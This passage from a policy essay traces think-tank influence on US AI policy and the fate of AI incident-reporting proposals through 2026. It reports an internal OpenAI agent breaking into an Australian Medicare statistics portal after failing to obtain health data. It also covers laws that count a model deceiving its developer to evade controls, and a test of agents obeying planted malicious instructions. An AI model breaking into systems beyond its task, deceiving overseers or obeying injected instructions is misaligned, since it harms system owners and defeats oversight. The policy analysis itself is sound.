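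In her 2025 interview, Toner described "a window in the aftermath of ChatGPT" when many people were shocked and concerned, and said that the discussion of regulation in 2023 was the most serious she had seen. She said that members of Congress commonly worried about fake videos and privacy, but fewer feared that a very intelligent system might take over. Some fairly senior people in the Biden administration did take that possibility seriously.

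By February 2025 she thought the momentum had "really dissipated" in the federal government, especially after the 2024 election, although some American states and the European Union were still pursuing rules. She didn't think public concern would necessarily bring it back. Many Americans told pollsters they were worried about AI, but in the surveys she had seen, at most about 1% named it or other new technology among their most important political issues.

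## Did people from these think tanks shape the 2023 response?

Ben Buchanan, who had co-written CSET's tests of GPT-3, was already working in the White House when OpenAI released ChatGPT. By the time President Biden signed his executive order in October 2023, Buchanan was the White House special adviser on AI. The think tanks may have influenced the government more through their former staff than through their publications, because a colleague who knows the subject can raise it in meetings with officials who may never read a report.

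People who argued about the think tanks' influence in 2023 often treated three separate claims as one: that the think tanks gave the government people who understood AI, that they gave it the argument about frontier risk, and that they pushed other concerns aside. Each claim needs its own evidence. For example, a senator might value an adviser from a think tank who understands language models, but still learn about the risk of extinction from the head of OpenAI.

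### From Georgetown to the White House

Jason Matheny, CSET's first director, held senior White House posts from March 2021 to June 2022, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). He then became head of RAND, a large research organisation that does much of its work for the US government. He had left the White House five months before ChatGPT appeared, so any influence he had on the 2023 measures came from outside it.

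While he was there, Matheny hired Buchanan, who directed CSET's project on AI and cybersecurity. Matheny used the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets agencies borrow staff from universities and non-profits. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the federal government reimbursed it every month. Buchanan told the Examiner that he followed all the ethics rules and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff".

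Ben Buchanan served first as a director on the National Security Council, according to the introduction in CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024), and became special adviser in June 2023. The Berkman Klein Center's *Ben Buchanan* describes him as responsible in that post for coordinating the administration's actions on AI. That would have included the companies' voluntary commitments in July and the executive order in October.

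Among the careers of former CSET staff, Buchanan's comes closest to showing that the centre trained someone who later handled frontier models in government. But his job title doesn't show that any provision of the order drew on CSET's research. The order's definition of a dangerous model left out disinformation, a risk he had tested GPT-3 for.

His influence is easier to see in an earlier decision, the restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, which the administration first announced in October 2022. The news site Semafor called him "one of the key architects" of the restrictions, according to the Examiner. ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber* credits a small White House team with acting before most people understood why computing power mattered. Chris McGuire, a former official, similarly said in CFR's *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working* that in 2021 and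 2022 the administration already had a theory that "scaling laws" would hold. Under these laws, models would keep improving predictably as developers used more computing power and data.

If these accounts are right, a few officials already expected before ChatGPT that models would become much more capable. They can't have taken that view from CSET's main paper on the subject, because Lohn and Musser predicted in January 2022 that growth in computing power would slow. Both accounts also date from years later, when events had supported that view. And the officials used it to hold back China, which is a different aim from making American models safer.

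These people also gained experience outside CSET. Matheny had come from IARPA, the intelligence research agency, where Dewey Murdick, CSET's director in 2023, had set up an office. Jeff Alstott had managed research there on subjects including AI and biosecurity before he worked in the Biden White House and then at RAND.

### RAND and the executive order

In April 2023, a month before Sam Altman proposed licensing to the Senate, Alstott was circulating a licensing plan in Congress. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, a Politico investigation (Bordelon, 2023), describes an email in which Alstott said he had shared the plan with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. He wrote that it was "not a RAND report" and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND confirmed the email and said he had made that request because the plan wasn't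 final.

That same month, Matheny told lawmakers that using large models to develop cyber weapons, biological weapons and mass disinformation "poses grave risks" (FCW, *AI/ML advancements outpacing federal policies, cyber experts warn*, 2023). He and Alstott both raised the risks of frontier models with Congress before the main papers on the subject came out in May and July.

RAND's part in the executive order is disputed. In September 2024 the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published a letter to Matheny from its senior Republican, Ted Cruz, who accused RAND of an "outsized role" in drafting the order. According to the letter, RAND described its contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions. Cruz relied instead on a later Politico report that Alstott and his colleagues had supplied substantial written drafts, especially for the safety and security section. RAND has said that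 Matheny himself had no role in writing the order.

Cruz was attacking the order, and much of his letter is about censorship. But one of his claims is easy to check. He wrote that the order "captures all six" of the recommendations Alstott gave the Senate in September 2023. Alstott (2023), in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, set them out six weeks before Biden signed it:

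| What Alstott asked for | What the order did |
|---|---|
| Owners of clusters with more than 10,000 advanced chips must report them, secure them and know who is using them for very large computations | Required reports on much larger clusters, and proposed reports on foreign customers who train large models |
| Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations must protect them from theft | Required developers to report how they protect them |
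| Independent assessors must check these models before, during and after training, and unsafe ones could be held back | Required developers to report their test results, with no power to hold a model back |
| A "safe harbor" where companies and government can share safety problems | No general equivalent |
| Companies that make DNA to order must know their customers | Covered in new screening rules for suppliers to federally funded research |
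| They must also screen orders for dangerous sequences | Covered in the same rules |

The order covers five of the six subjects, a close match for a document of this kind. But Cruz overstated the match, because Alstott mostly wanted to require companies to do things, while the order mostly required them to report what they were doing.

The thresholds for computing clusters also differ. The leading AI chip of 2023 could perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so the order's threshold of 10²⁰ operations a second meant roughly 100,000 chips, ten times Alstott's figure. The order's threshold for models, 10²⁶ operations, matches his, but Anderljung and colleagues had suggested the same number in July. RAND's statement that it made recommendations is better evidence of influence than these similarities.

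### Two witnesses who disagreed

Alstott presented his requests on 19 September at a hearing of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, where Murdick also testified. The transcript, *Advanced Technology* (2023), shows that they disagreed about one of the year's main fears, biological attacks aided by AI. Alstott said that existing AI could already help a terrorist carry out such an attack, and that better models would lower the barriers until one person could cause a pandemic that killed millions.

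In *Written testimony of Dr. Dewey Murdick*, Murdick (2023) wrote that recent reports about chatbots and pandemics might exaggerate the threat. Anyone who wanted to do harm could already find scientific protocols online, learn basic laboratory techniques from YouTube, or order a school kit for engineering bacteria. At this stage, he wrote, a chatbot was a convenient way of gathering such information. He was more worried that companies selling custom DNA didn't have to screen their orders.

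Alstott and Murdick both wanted compulsory screening, but they differed over how much a chatbot adds to what a determined person can find without one. RAND was running an experiment on that question, in which some teams planned a biological attack with AI and others without it. Alstott told the senators that the experiment wasn't finished and that he couldn't discuss interim results. His written claim that models could assist an attacker may have been true, but it didn't answer Murdick, because it didn't establish how much more they would help than a library could.

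Murdick was also less worried about superintelligence. He said such systems didn't exist and nobody really knew how to build them, though he wanted researchers to watch for signs that this was changing. He thought the urgent task was to collect voluntary and compulsory reports of harm from AI, because every day of delay meant less information. Arnold and Toner had put the same request first in their 2021 brief, so a senator could hear one of the explainers' ideas from the head of the centre that had published it and ask him about it.

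Politico described the hearing as testimony on AI's long-term risks, which fits Alstott's testimony much better than Murdick's. It also quoted Senator Mitt Romney's remark that the testimony had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". The witnesses may have strengthened Romney's fear, but they didn't cause it. Before any of them spoke, he had said in his opening statement that he was more terrified of AI than hopeful about it, and had mentioned testing models before release, creating a new agency and tracking powerful chips.

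His next remarks are better evidence of how well prepared the Senate was. He told the witnesses that he understood about half of their recommendations, then added that even this might be an overstatement. He didn't think senators could draft a bill that dealt with the different stages of AI development, and wanted to put someone in charge who could hire the necessary experts.

Senator James Lankford asked what "responsible AI" meant, which he said he had asked just about everybody. Alstott compared the phrase to "responsible rocket ships" and said officials first had to say which harms they cared about. Earlier in the hearing, Murdick had said that the terminology of AI safety was "still in flux in some ways". CSET had been teaching that terminology for more than two years, but neither senator seems to have found it very useful.

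### CNAS and CSET turn to frontier models

CNAS went further than CSET in arguing for new rules. It published *Frontier AI Regulation* on its website in July 2023, and some of the paper's authors later wrote in Lawfare that the paper had introduced the term "frontier" AI models. Later in July, CNAS's *Response to OSTP "National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence Request for Information"* recommended that the White House science office support safety research and assess the risks of frontier models around the time of their release.

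Paul Scharre of CNAS went further. His 2021 report on military AI endorsed no particular measure, but by October 2023 he was advocating licences for advanced AI, according to Bordelon. An article he wrote for Foreign Policy, which CNAS (2023) promoted in July, suggests one reason for the change. He wrote that AI had spread quickly until recently, with open-source models readily available online, but that developers had now shifted to large models. A government can license a few companies that train very large models much more easily than thousands of programmers who download small ones. CNAS says it takes no institutional positions, so this was Scharre's own view.

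CSET mostly brought people together to discuss the subject. That summer it held workshops with CNAS on how a regulation might define frontier AI and what it might require of developers. Toner and Fist write in *Regulating the AI Frontier* that the participants included both supporters and sceptics of regulation, and that staff from Microsoft and OpenAI served as technical contributors. Companies that such rules would cover were therefore helping to work out how to write them, but they were hard to leave out because they had much of the relevant knowledge.

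CSET's main publication on the subject came out in October 2023, the month of the executive order. *Skating to Where the Puck Is Going* reports on an online discussion that CSET and Google DeepMind hosted in July, one of a series that DeepMind organised. CSET's *Summary of “Skating to Where the Puck is Going”* lists the dangerous abilities that developers were testing for, from helping to make weapons to "situational awareness", such as detecting that it is being tested. The list fills the largest gap in the 2021 accident brief and closely resembles the one in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, which DeepMind researchers had led. CSET had also taken the categories of robustness, specification and assurance from DeepMind, so this was the second time it had explained the subject to officials using categories that the company had helped to develop. CSET noted that the conclusions didn't necessarily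 represent its own views or DeepMind's.

The participants anticipated risks better than the earlier explainers had. They expected language models to become riskier as the models learned to use tools, remember, plan and work with other systems, which is a fair description of the agents that caused trouble in 2026. They recommended requiring developers to report on their models, supporting independent testers, and spreading AI expertise more evenly, especially into government. They also wanted governments and developers to consider crisis plans for AI accidents, which would have fit in Arnold and Toner's brief.

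The advice was sound, but it came too late to have much effect on the order. The participants may have given officials the same advice in person over the summer.

### Why so many new think tanks?

If the older groups had been enough, it is reasonable to ask why people founded several new ones in 2023. Matsakis (2023), in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, a report for Semafor, described three:

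| Organisation | Money | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Its co-founder, Eric Gastfriend | To become a major influence on AI policy |
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | Rethink Priorities, a think tank that Open Philanthropy had given $2.7 million to study AI governance | To reduce the risks of frontier AI |
| Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute | Anonymous donors in technology and finance | To find political solutions to possible catastrophic risks |

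None of the founders told Matsakis that CSET or CNAS had failed. A person familiar with the matter said the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy was coordinating with CNAS, which suggests that its staff saw the older group as a partner. Donors may also have responded to the sudden public interest in AI, and might have done so no matter how good the existing groups were.

But some of the newcomers did things that CSET didn't. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which had started only in August, published opinion polls, had met two dozen lawmakers by October and planned to lobby formally. Its founder, Daniel Colson, said its main focus was superintelligence, and asked what would happen if someone scaled GPT-4 up by a billion. Murdick had just told the Senate there was probably some time before such systems arrived. Anyone who expected them sooner would have found CSET too cautious,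 whatever they thought of its research.

### The dispute over money

The best-known criticism of the think tanks' influence came from Politico in October 2023 and concerned Open Philanthropy, CSET's main funder. Open Philanthropy had also given money to CNAS and, that spring, more than $15 million to RAND to spend at Matheny's discretion. In 2022 it had set aside nearly $3 million for what became the first group of fellows at the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that pays for technology specialists to work in government and think tanks.

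More than a dozen AI fellows were working in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The three senators leading AI legislation with the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. So did Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing to license advanced AI. His fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, had co-written the 2019 essay on structural risk.

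The main critics in Politico's reporting were Deborah Raji of Berkeley, who had written about the limits of technical safety research, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University, who had co-written the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in 2022. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight raised a separate objection about ethics.

| Objection | Reply |
|---|---|
| Raji and Venkatasubramanian: a focus on speculative dangers draws Congress away from harms that AI already causes | RAND: analysts can discuss catastrophic risks and other effects at the same time. CSET: some of its researchers emphasise present harms |
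| Raji: licences would entrench the leading companies | Open Philanthropy: rules for frontier models would cost companies like OpenAI and Anthropic more than start-ups |
| Venkatasubramanian: lawmakers may not know about their advisers' conflicts of interest | CSET: it has "complete and independent discretion" over its research. RAND: its rules prevent funders from influencing its results |
| Stretton: fellows shouldn't work on issues in which their funder has an interest | Horizon: it pursues no particular policy and doesn't choose the offices where fellows work. Open Philanthropy: it had no active role in selecting or placing them |

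The disagreement about licences arises partly because the two sides have different competitors in mind. Open Philanthropy is right that the rule would spare a small company that builds an app on someone else's model, since it would need no licence. A company that wanted to train a rival to GPT-4 would need one. A $5 million licence would add only 5% to the cost of a $100 million training run, but a refusal or a two-year wait could keep the company out of the market altogether. Raji's objection is strongest if the licensing office is slow or too friendly with the companies it already knows.

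Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main backer, had invested in Anthropic, and Matheny had joined a trust that helps oversee the company. Moskovitz told Politico that any returns would go to philanthropy, and RAND called Matheny a "financially disinterested trustee". Altman wanted licences, but Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had said in June that licensing looked "like picking winners". Clark's objection makes it harder to explain the think tanks' support for licences as a favour to Anthropic.

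Horizon's assurance that it doesn't screen fellows for their beliefs is a little weaker than it sounds, because people already interested in catastrophic risk were probably more likely to apply, even if interviewers never asked about it. In an August 2022 document, Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider people "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks", but also that the programme valued "ideological diversity" and didn't expect any particular worldview.

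In the Fortune newsletter *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, Lazzaro (2023) called the foundation's influence covert, but also reported that five large technology companies spent nearly $69 million lobbying the federal government in 2022. That was about 23 times what Open Philanthropy had set aside for the first fellows. The fellowship was only part of the foundation's spending, though, and a fellow who helps draft a bill may have more influence than a lobbyist who asks for a meeting.

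Critics and supporters agreed that Washington badly lacked technical staff. Zwetsloot said that government offices should have permanent experts of their own, partly so that corporate lobbyists couldn't overpower them, and that he hoped programmes like his would one day be unnecessary. At the September hearing, Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon official at the think tank CSIS, recalled a "dramatic shortage of AI talent" in government. This shortage is the best evidence that the think tanks and fellows supplied something officials needed. It also made their influence harder to check, because officials with no other expert to consult can't easily tell when their adviser's view is unusual.

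### Did other concerns lose out?

Venkatasubramanian gave the best reason to think so, arguing that Congress pays attention to a technology only briefly, so lawmakers may get "one shot" at a law before they move on. RAND replied that analysts can discuss several risks at once, which is true, but a committee has a limited number of hearings and a bill has a limited number of sponsors. Raji added that the groups concerned with present harms had less money and were less organised.

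Even so, policymakers did hear from those groups. When Matheny testified to a Senate committee on 8 March 2023, the other two witnesses were Venkatasubramanian and Alexandra Reeve Givens, who led the Center for Democracy and Technology, according to the witness list in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-25* (2023). Raji attended Schumer's forum on AI in September. Later that month, Senator Cory Booker attended a briefing that civil rights and consumer groups held at the Capitol. The October order had sections on workers, civil rights and privacy, as well as the safety section that RAND had advised on.

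Senator Maggie Hassan, who chaired the hearing with Alstott and Murdick, saw the opposite imbalance. She said Congress had paid considerable attention to many of AI's risks to public safety but less to catastrophic ones. She wanted more work on catastrophic risk, so she had a reason to see it as neglected, just as Raji and Venkatasubramanian had reasons to see their own concerns as neglected.

Neither critic named a bill or hearing that Congress had dropped to make room for catastrophic risk. An example would be hard to find even if they were right, because there is no transcript of a hearing that no committee scheduled.

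## What became of the proposals after 2023?

By late 2026 three American states had passed laws requiring AI companies to report certain incidents, and the federal government was examining some models before release. Arnold and Toner had asked for measures like these in 2021, but most of them resulted from other people's work and were a response to frontier models rather than to the fragile systems described in the accident brief.

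| Request in 2021 | Position in late 2026 | Evidence that the brief contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Share reports of accidents and near misses | Adopted in part: laws in three states and the EU, but no general federal system | CSET kept making the case, but California's law has other documented sources |
| Pay for safety research | Adopted on a small scale, in 2023 and 2024 | Weak: other people negotiated the programme, though CSET's main funder helped pay for it |
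| Create standards and a public testbed | Reinvented as government testing of frontier models | None documented |
| Work across borders | Reinvented as a network of testing bodies and a series of declarations | None documented |

### Reporting accidents

CSET was still making its first request in March 2024, when it proposed combining compulsory reports from companies with voluntary reports and complaints from citizens. It had studied other industries and found that voluntary reporting in health care missed incidents and produced data that nobody could compare. Compulsory reports, the last of several options in the 2021 brief, were now central to the proposal.

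In January 2025, Dixon and Frase's *AI Incidents* set out what a compulsory incident report should contain. A company would describe the harm, its causes and its severity, attach technical documents about the system, and say who was affected and how it had responded. Dixon and Frase also wanted companies to have to report near misses, such as a driverless car running a stop sign at an empty junction. They recommended that an independent agency investigate incidents, since some facts may not be apparent when a company files its report. CSET intended the same list to guide voluntary and citizen reports. Another CSET report later that year also called for compulsory reporting, according to Mitchell (2025), in *Georgetown researchers recommend mandatory AI incident reporting to help manage risks*.

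That November, *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) compared reporting in nine American industries, from nuclear power to pesticides. It found that reporting systems usually aim either to help an industry learn or to hold companies responsible, and seldom manage both. If the agency that collects voluntary reports can also impose fines, companies will tell it less. Aviation avoids this problem partly by having many channels, with at least eight voluntary programmes for pilots, technicians and other workers. Wei and Heim also thought that independent collections such as McGregor's AI Incident Database often lacked the information needed for learning, because neither companies nor governments had committed to contributing.

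They cite both Murdick and Arnold among the experts who had endorsed incident reporting, so people from CSET were visible in this debate. But the two appear in a list with senators and other researchers, which doesn't show who persuaded whom. The accident brief also stayed in circulation. *Incident reporting*, an undated proposal for an international system, links to it.

As of July 2025, Wei and Heim counted only two jurisdictions, China and the European Union, that had made companies report incidents involving general-purpose AI. A 2023 Chinese regulation requires companies to report illegal content, which has more to do with censorship than with accidents. In the EU, Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national regulators. Article 55 separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents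 to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI signed, suggests reporting a serious cybersecurity breach within five days.

California came next, and the sources of its law are fairly easy to trace. After vetoing a stricter bill in 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of academics for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended a reporting system and said it was building on a recommendation from the National AI Advisory Committee, which advises the president. It also mentioned the air accident investigators that Arnold and Toner had used as a model, as almost everyone who writes about incident reporting does. CSET may have influenced the committee or the academics, but the shared example isn't good evidence of that.

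The academics thought that one advantage of reporting was that regulators would not have to list every danger in advance. The legislators did much more listing. Their law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, defines four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone steals, changes or gains access to a frontier model's weights (its learned parameters) without permission, and this results in death or injury.
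- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its own developer to get around controls, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, and that takes one of a few forms. According to an analysis by the California Assembly, one of these forms is a model evading the control of its developer or user.

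Under SB 53, developers must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if anyone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* gives the maximum penalty as $1 million per violation, a small sum for a company that trains frontier models.

New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's. But Arnold and Toner had made their request to the federal government, which has actively opposed state regulation of frontier AI, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Members of Congress had introduced bills for voluntary reporting through NIST, which would have come close to the original request, but none had become law by July 2025. Congress did pass a law in 2022 requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cyberattacks,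 which Arnold and Toner had cited as a precedent for AI when it was still a proposal.

### What the duties would have changed in Australia

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. It then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency that runs the public health insurance scheme Medicare. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which reconstructs the events from documents tabled in parliament.

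OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September it emailed an inbox where the public can report security flaws. Services Australia read the message the following afternoon and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and Australia's own AI Safety Institute did not hear about it until nine days after the email.

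The delay between the breach and the email was 83 days. A reporting deadline normally starts when a company discovers an incident, so it could have shortened only the last part of that delay. If OpenAI discovered the breach on 12 August, three existing deadlines would have worked out like this:

| Deadline | Time allowed | Latest date for a report | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's law, in force from 2027 | 72 hours | 15 August | 57 |
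| EU code of practice, for a serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | 17 August | 59 |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days | 27 August | 69 |
| What OpenAI did | None applied | 10 September | 83 |

The breach went unnoticed for 54 days, about two-thirds of the delay in reporting it. The other 29 days passed after the discovery because OpenAI wanted to finish investigating first, the company has said, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026). OpenAI has also said that it should have shared its early findings sooner.

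It is also doubtful that any of these rules would have applied. OpenAI told Services Australia that the agent had read parts of internal program files and created a small test file, but that there was no evidence it had seen patients' records. Nobody died, and the damage was far below $1 billion. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California had already decided that a more serious case, the July break-in at Hugging Face, did not meet the threshold in SB 53. Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, thought Newsom should have signed the stricter bill instead. That bill would also have counted a model acting on its own without a user's request, provided this clearly increased the risk of a disaster.

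The EU's AI Act has a different gap, because it exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. OpenAI could argue that the exemption covered this agent because it was internal, though a regulator might reply that breaking into a real government website does not count as testing.

The Australians would not necessarily have learned anything through either law, because governments designed these reporting duties to oversee companies rather than to warn victims. Under SB 53, a company reports to California's Office of Emergency Services, which may pass the report to other state bodies or the federal government. The law makes no provision for warning a foreign agency whose website an agent has entered. A European report would go to Brussels.

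CSET's proposal fits the case better. Dixon and Frase define a near miss as an event that could have caused harm but didn't, because of luck or intervention. An agent that could run commands on a government health server and happened to do little damage seems to meet that definition. Arnold and Toner's original request would have covered the breach too, but the legislators set a higher threshold. They may have wanted to spare companies from reporting trivial faults, but the law did not cover the first serious examples of the behaviour it was supposed to reveal.

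The voluntary system did no better. The AI Incident Database lists the Medicare breach as incident 1707, with five reports, but its editors could hardly have learned of the breach before the government did.

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It wanted the law to require developers to monitor their most capable models for possible serious incidents during training and evaluation. This would address the longest part of the Australian delay, because a company can't report what it hasn't seen, but it wouldn't change the threshold. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a guide to carrying out SB 53, also concludes that California needs to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

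Australia's own response was stronger. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, had complained that OpenAI took "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). In November his government announced plans for a regulator that could penalise companies for failing to notify it "rapidly" of cybersecurity incidents. It also accepted 18 recommendations from an internal review. The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) describes the reporting proposal more firmly than the review did. The review recommended that the government "consider" compulsory, time-limited reports, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). These would cover "misaligned behaviour", a term that applies regardless of how much harm results. The government has not yet legislated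 but expects to do so in 2027.

Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports another recommendation, which was to consider a new criminal offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to stop a model from causing harm. Wei and Heim's finding about fines is relevant because OpenAI discovered the breach by searching its old records, and a company that risks prosecution for what it finds has a reason to search less carefully. A duty to monitor would reduce that problem, and so would lighter penalties for companies that report promptly. Australia will also need people who can handle the reports, since in September an urgent warning waited in an inbox for a day and a half. The Australian Computer Society asked where those people were in the plan.

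### Money for safety research

In February 2023 the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of America's university research, announced a programme called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. It offered $20 million over two years. Open Philanthropy and its partner foundation, Good Ventures, provided part of the money. NSF awarded the first $10.9 million that autumn.

The NSF call sought systems that could withstand extreme events, and ways to monitor them for unsafe behaviour. This was close to what Arnold and Toner had requested, and NSF was one of the two agencies they had named.

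However, a participant's account suggests that the programme had a different origin. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety announced the programme on the forum LessWrong, in *$20 Million in NSF Grants for Safety Research* (2023), and wrote that it followed a year of negotiation, so the talks must have begun well before ChatGPT. Hendrycks had also co-written *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, which covers the same two topics, so the language of the call resembles his work at least as much as CSET's. Open Philanthropy supported both the argument and the research, but this does not show that anyone at NSF had acted on the brief.

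The new programme came to about $10 million a year, some of it from philanthropists. That was small beside the billions spent on AI research each year. The call provided for two rounds of applications, in 2023 and 2024, so the funding was more of an experiment than a permanent budget.

NSF and NIST also committed $20 million in May 2023 to an institute on trustworthy AI led by the University of Maryland, but its subject was much broader than accidents. In July 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for research on keeping advanced systems under human control, with support from other governments, companies and charities.

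### From a public testbed to private access

The Biden administration announced an AI Safety Institute at NIST in November 2023, during the Bletchley Park summit, instead of the public testbed that Arnold and Toner had proposed for the agency. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute examine new models before release. The institute and its British counterpart then tested a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 for abilities in areas such as biology and hacking.

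These were tests for dangerous capabilities, as Shevlane and colleagues had recommended, not the reliability tests described in CSET's brief. The institute was in the agency Arnold and Toner had chosen, but there is no documented link between their proposal and its creation.

Two free tools released in 2024 came closer to the testbed. NIST's Dioptra lets developers and customers see how well a model withstands attacks, and the British institute's Inspect is a toolkit for evaluating language models. A company can use either without government permission. But neither provides the common definition of safe AI that Arnold and Toner thought was missing, so a buyer still has to decide what result is good enough.

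President Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025, on his first day back in office. That June the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, removing "safety" from its name, and focused it on national security and American competitiveness. The center still tested models. In September 2025 it reported the results of a robustness test in which agents built on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek were 12 times more likely than those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted where they would encounter them.

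The government went further in June 2026, when an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give officials access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any intention of requiring licences. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) reports that on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. It also reports that OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. After Anthropic's 19-day withdrawal, other companies may not feel free to refuse a voluntary test.

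The government went much further than Arnold and Toner, who had not asked for any power to hold a model back. Its testing was also more secretive than their public testbed would have been. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, 2026). A test whose method and results are secret is little help to a hospital choosing a diagnostic tool.

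Testing before release would probably not have prevented the Medicare breach either. The agent was already working inside OpenAI on a task the company had set, so a 30-day window before release would have started too late. For such cases, inspectors would need access to a company's internal systems while it develops and tests a model.

### Other countries

Governments have since tried every kind of cooperation that Arnold and Toner suggested. The International Organization for Standardization published a standard for managing AI systems in December 2023. The OECD set up a group on AI incidents, launched its public monitor and wrote definitions of an incident and a hazard. Dixon and Frase then adapted those definitions for CSET's proposal, so the documented influence in this case is the OECD's on CSET.

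The nearest thing to a research alliance began at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where governments agreed to connect their new safety institutes. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco that November. Its members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. They have run joint tests, including some of agents in several languages, to check whether different institutes get the same results from the same model. In December 2025 the network changed its name to refer to measurement, evaluation and science instead of safety.

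The network grew out of the summits that followed ChatGPT, and its history can be explained without the 2021 brief. Its role is also narrower than Arnold and Toner might have hoped, because comparing test methods doesn't create a way to pass on urgent warnings. Australia belonged to the network and had its own safety institute, but the institute learned of the Medicare breach nine days after OpenAI's email.

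China signed the declaration at Bletchley Park in 2023, and its officials discussed AI risks with American officials in Geneva the following May. These steps began the engagement Arnold and Toner had suggested, but China is not in the network. International meetings have moved away from safety towards investment, adoption and national control over AI, according to CSIS, although recent advances in the models have revived interest in the risks.

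The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, of 9 November 2026, was an attempt to bring safety back. Its signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that six countries signed, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

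The promise to share alerts is the part of the Call most relevant to the Australian case, and OpenAI has now made it. But the Call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, so a company could wait 29 days after discovering a breach, as OpenAI did, without clearly breaking that promise. The Call also lacks important signatories, including the governments of the United States and China, where companies build most of the leading models, and Google, one of the few companies with a frontier model.
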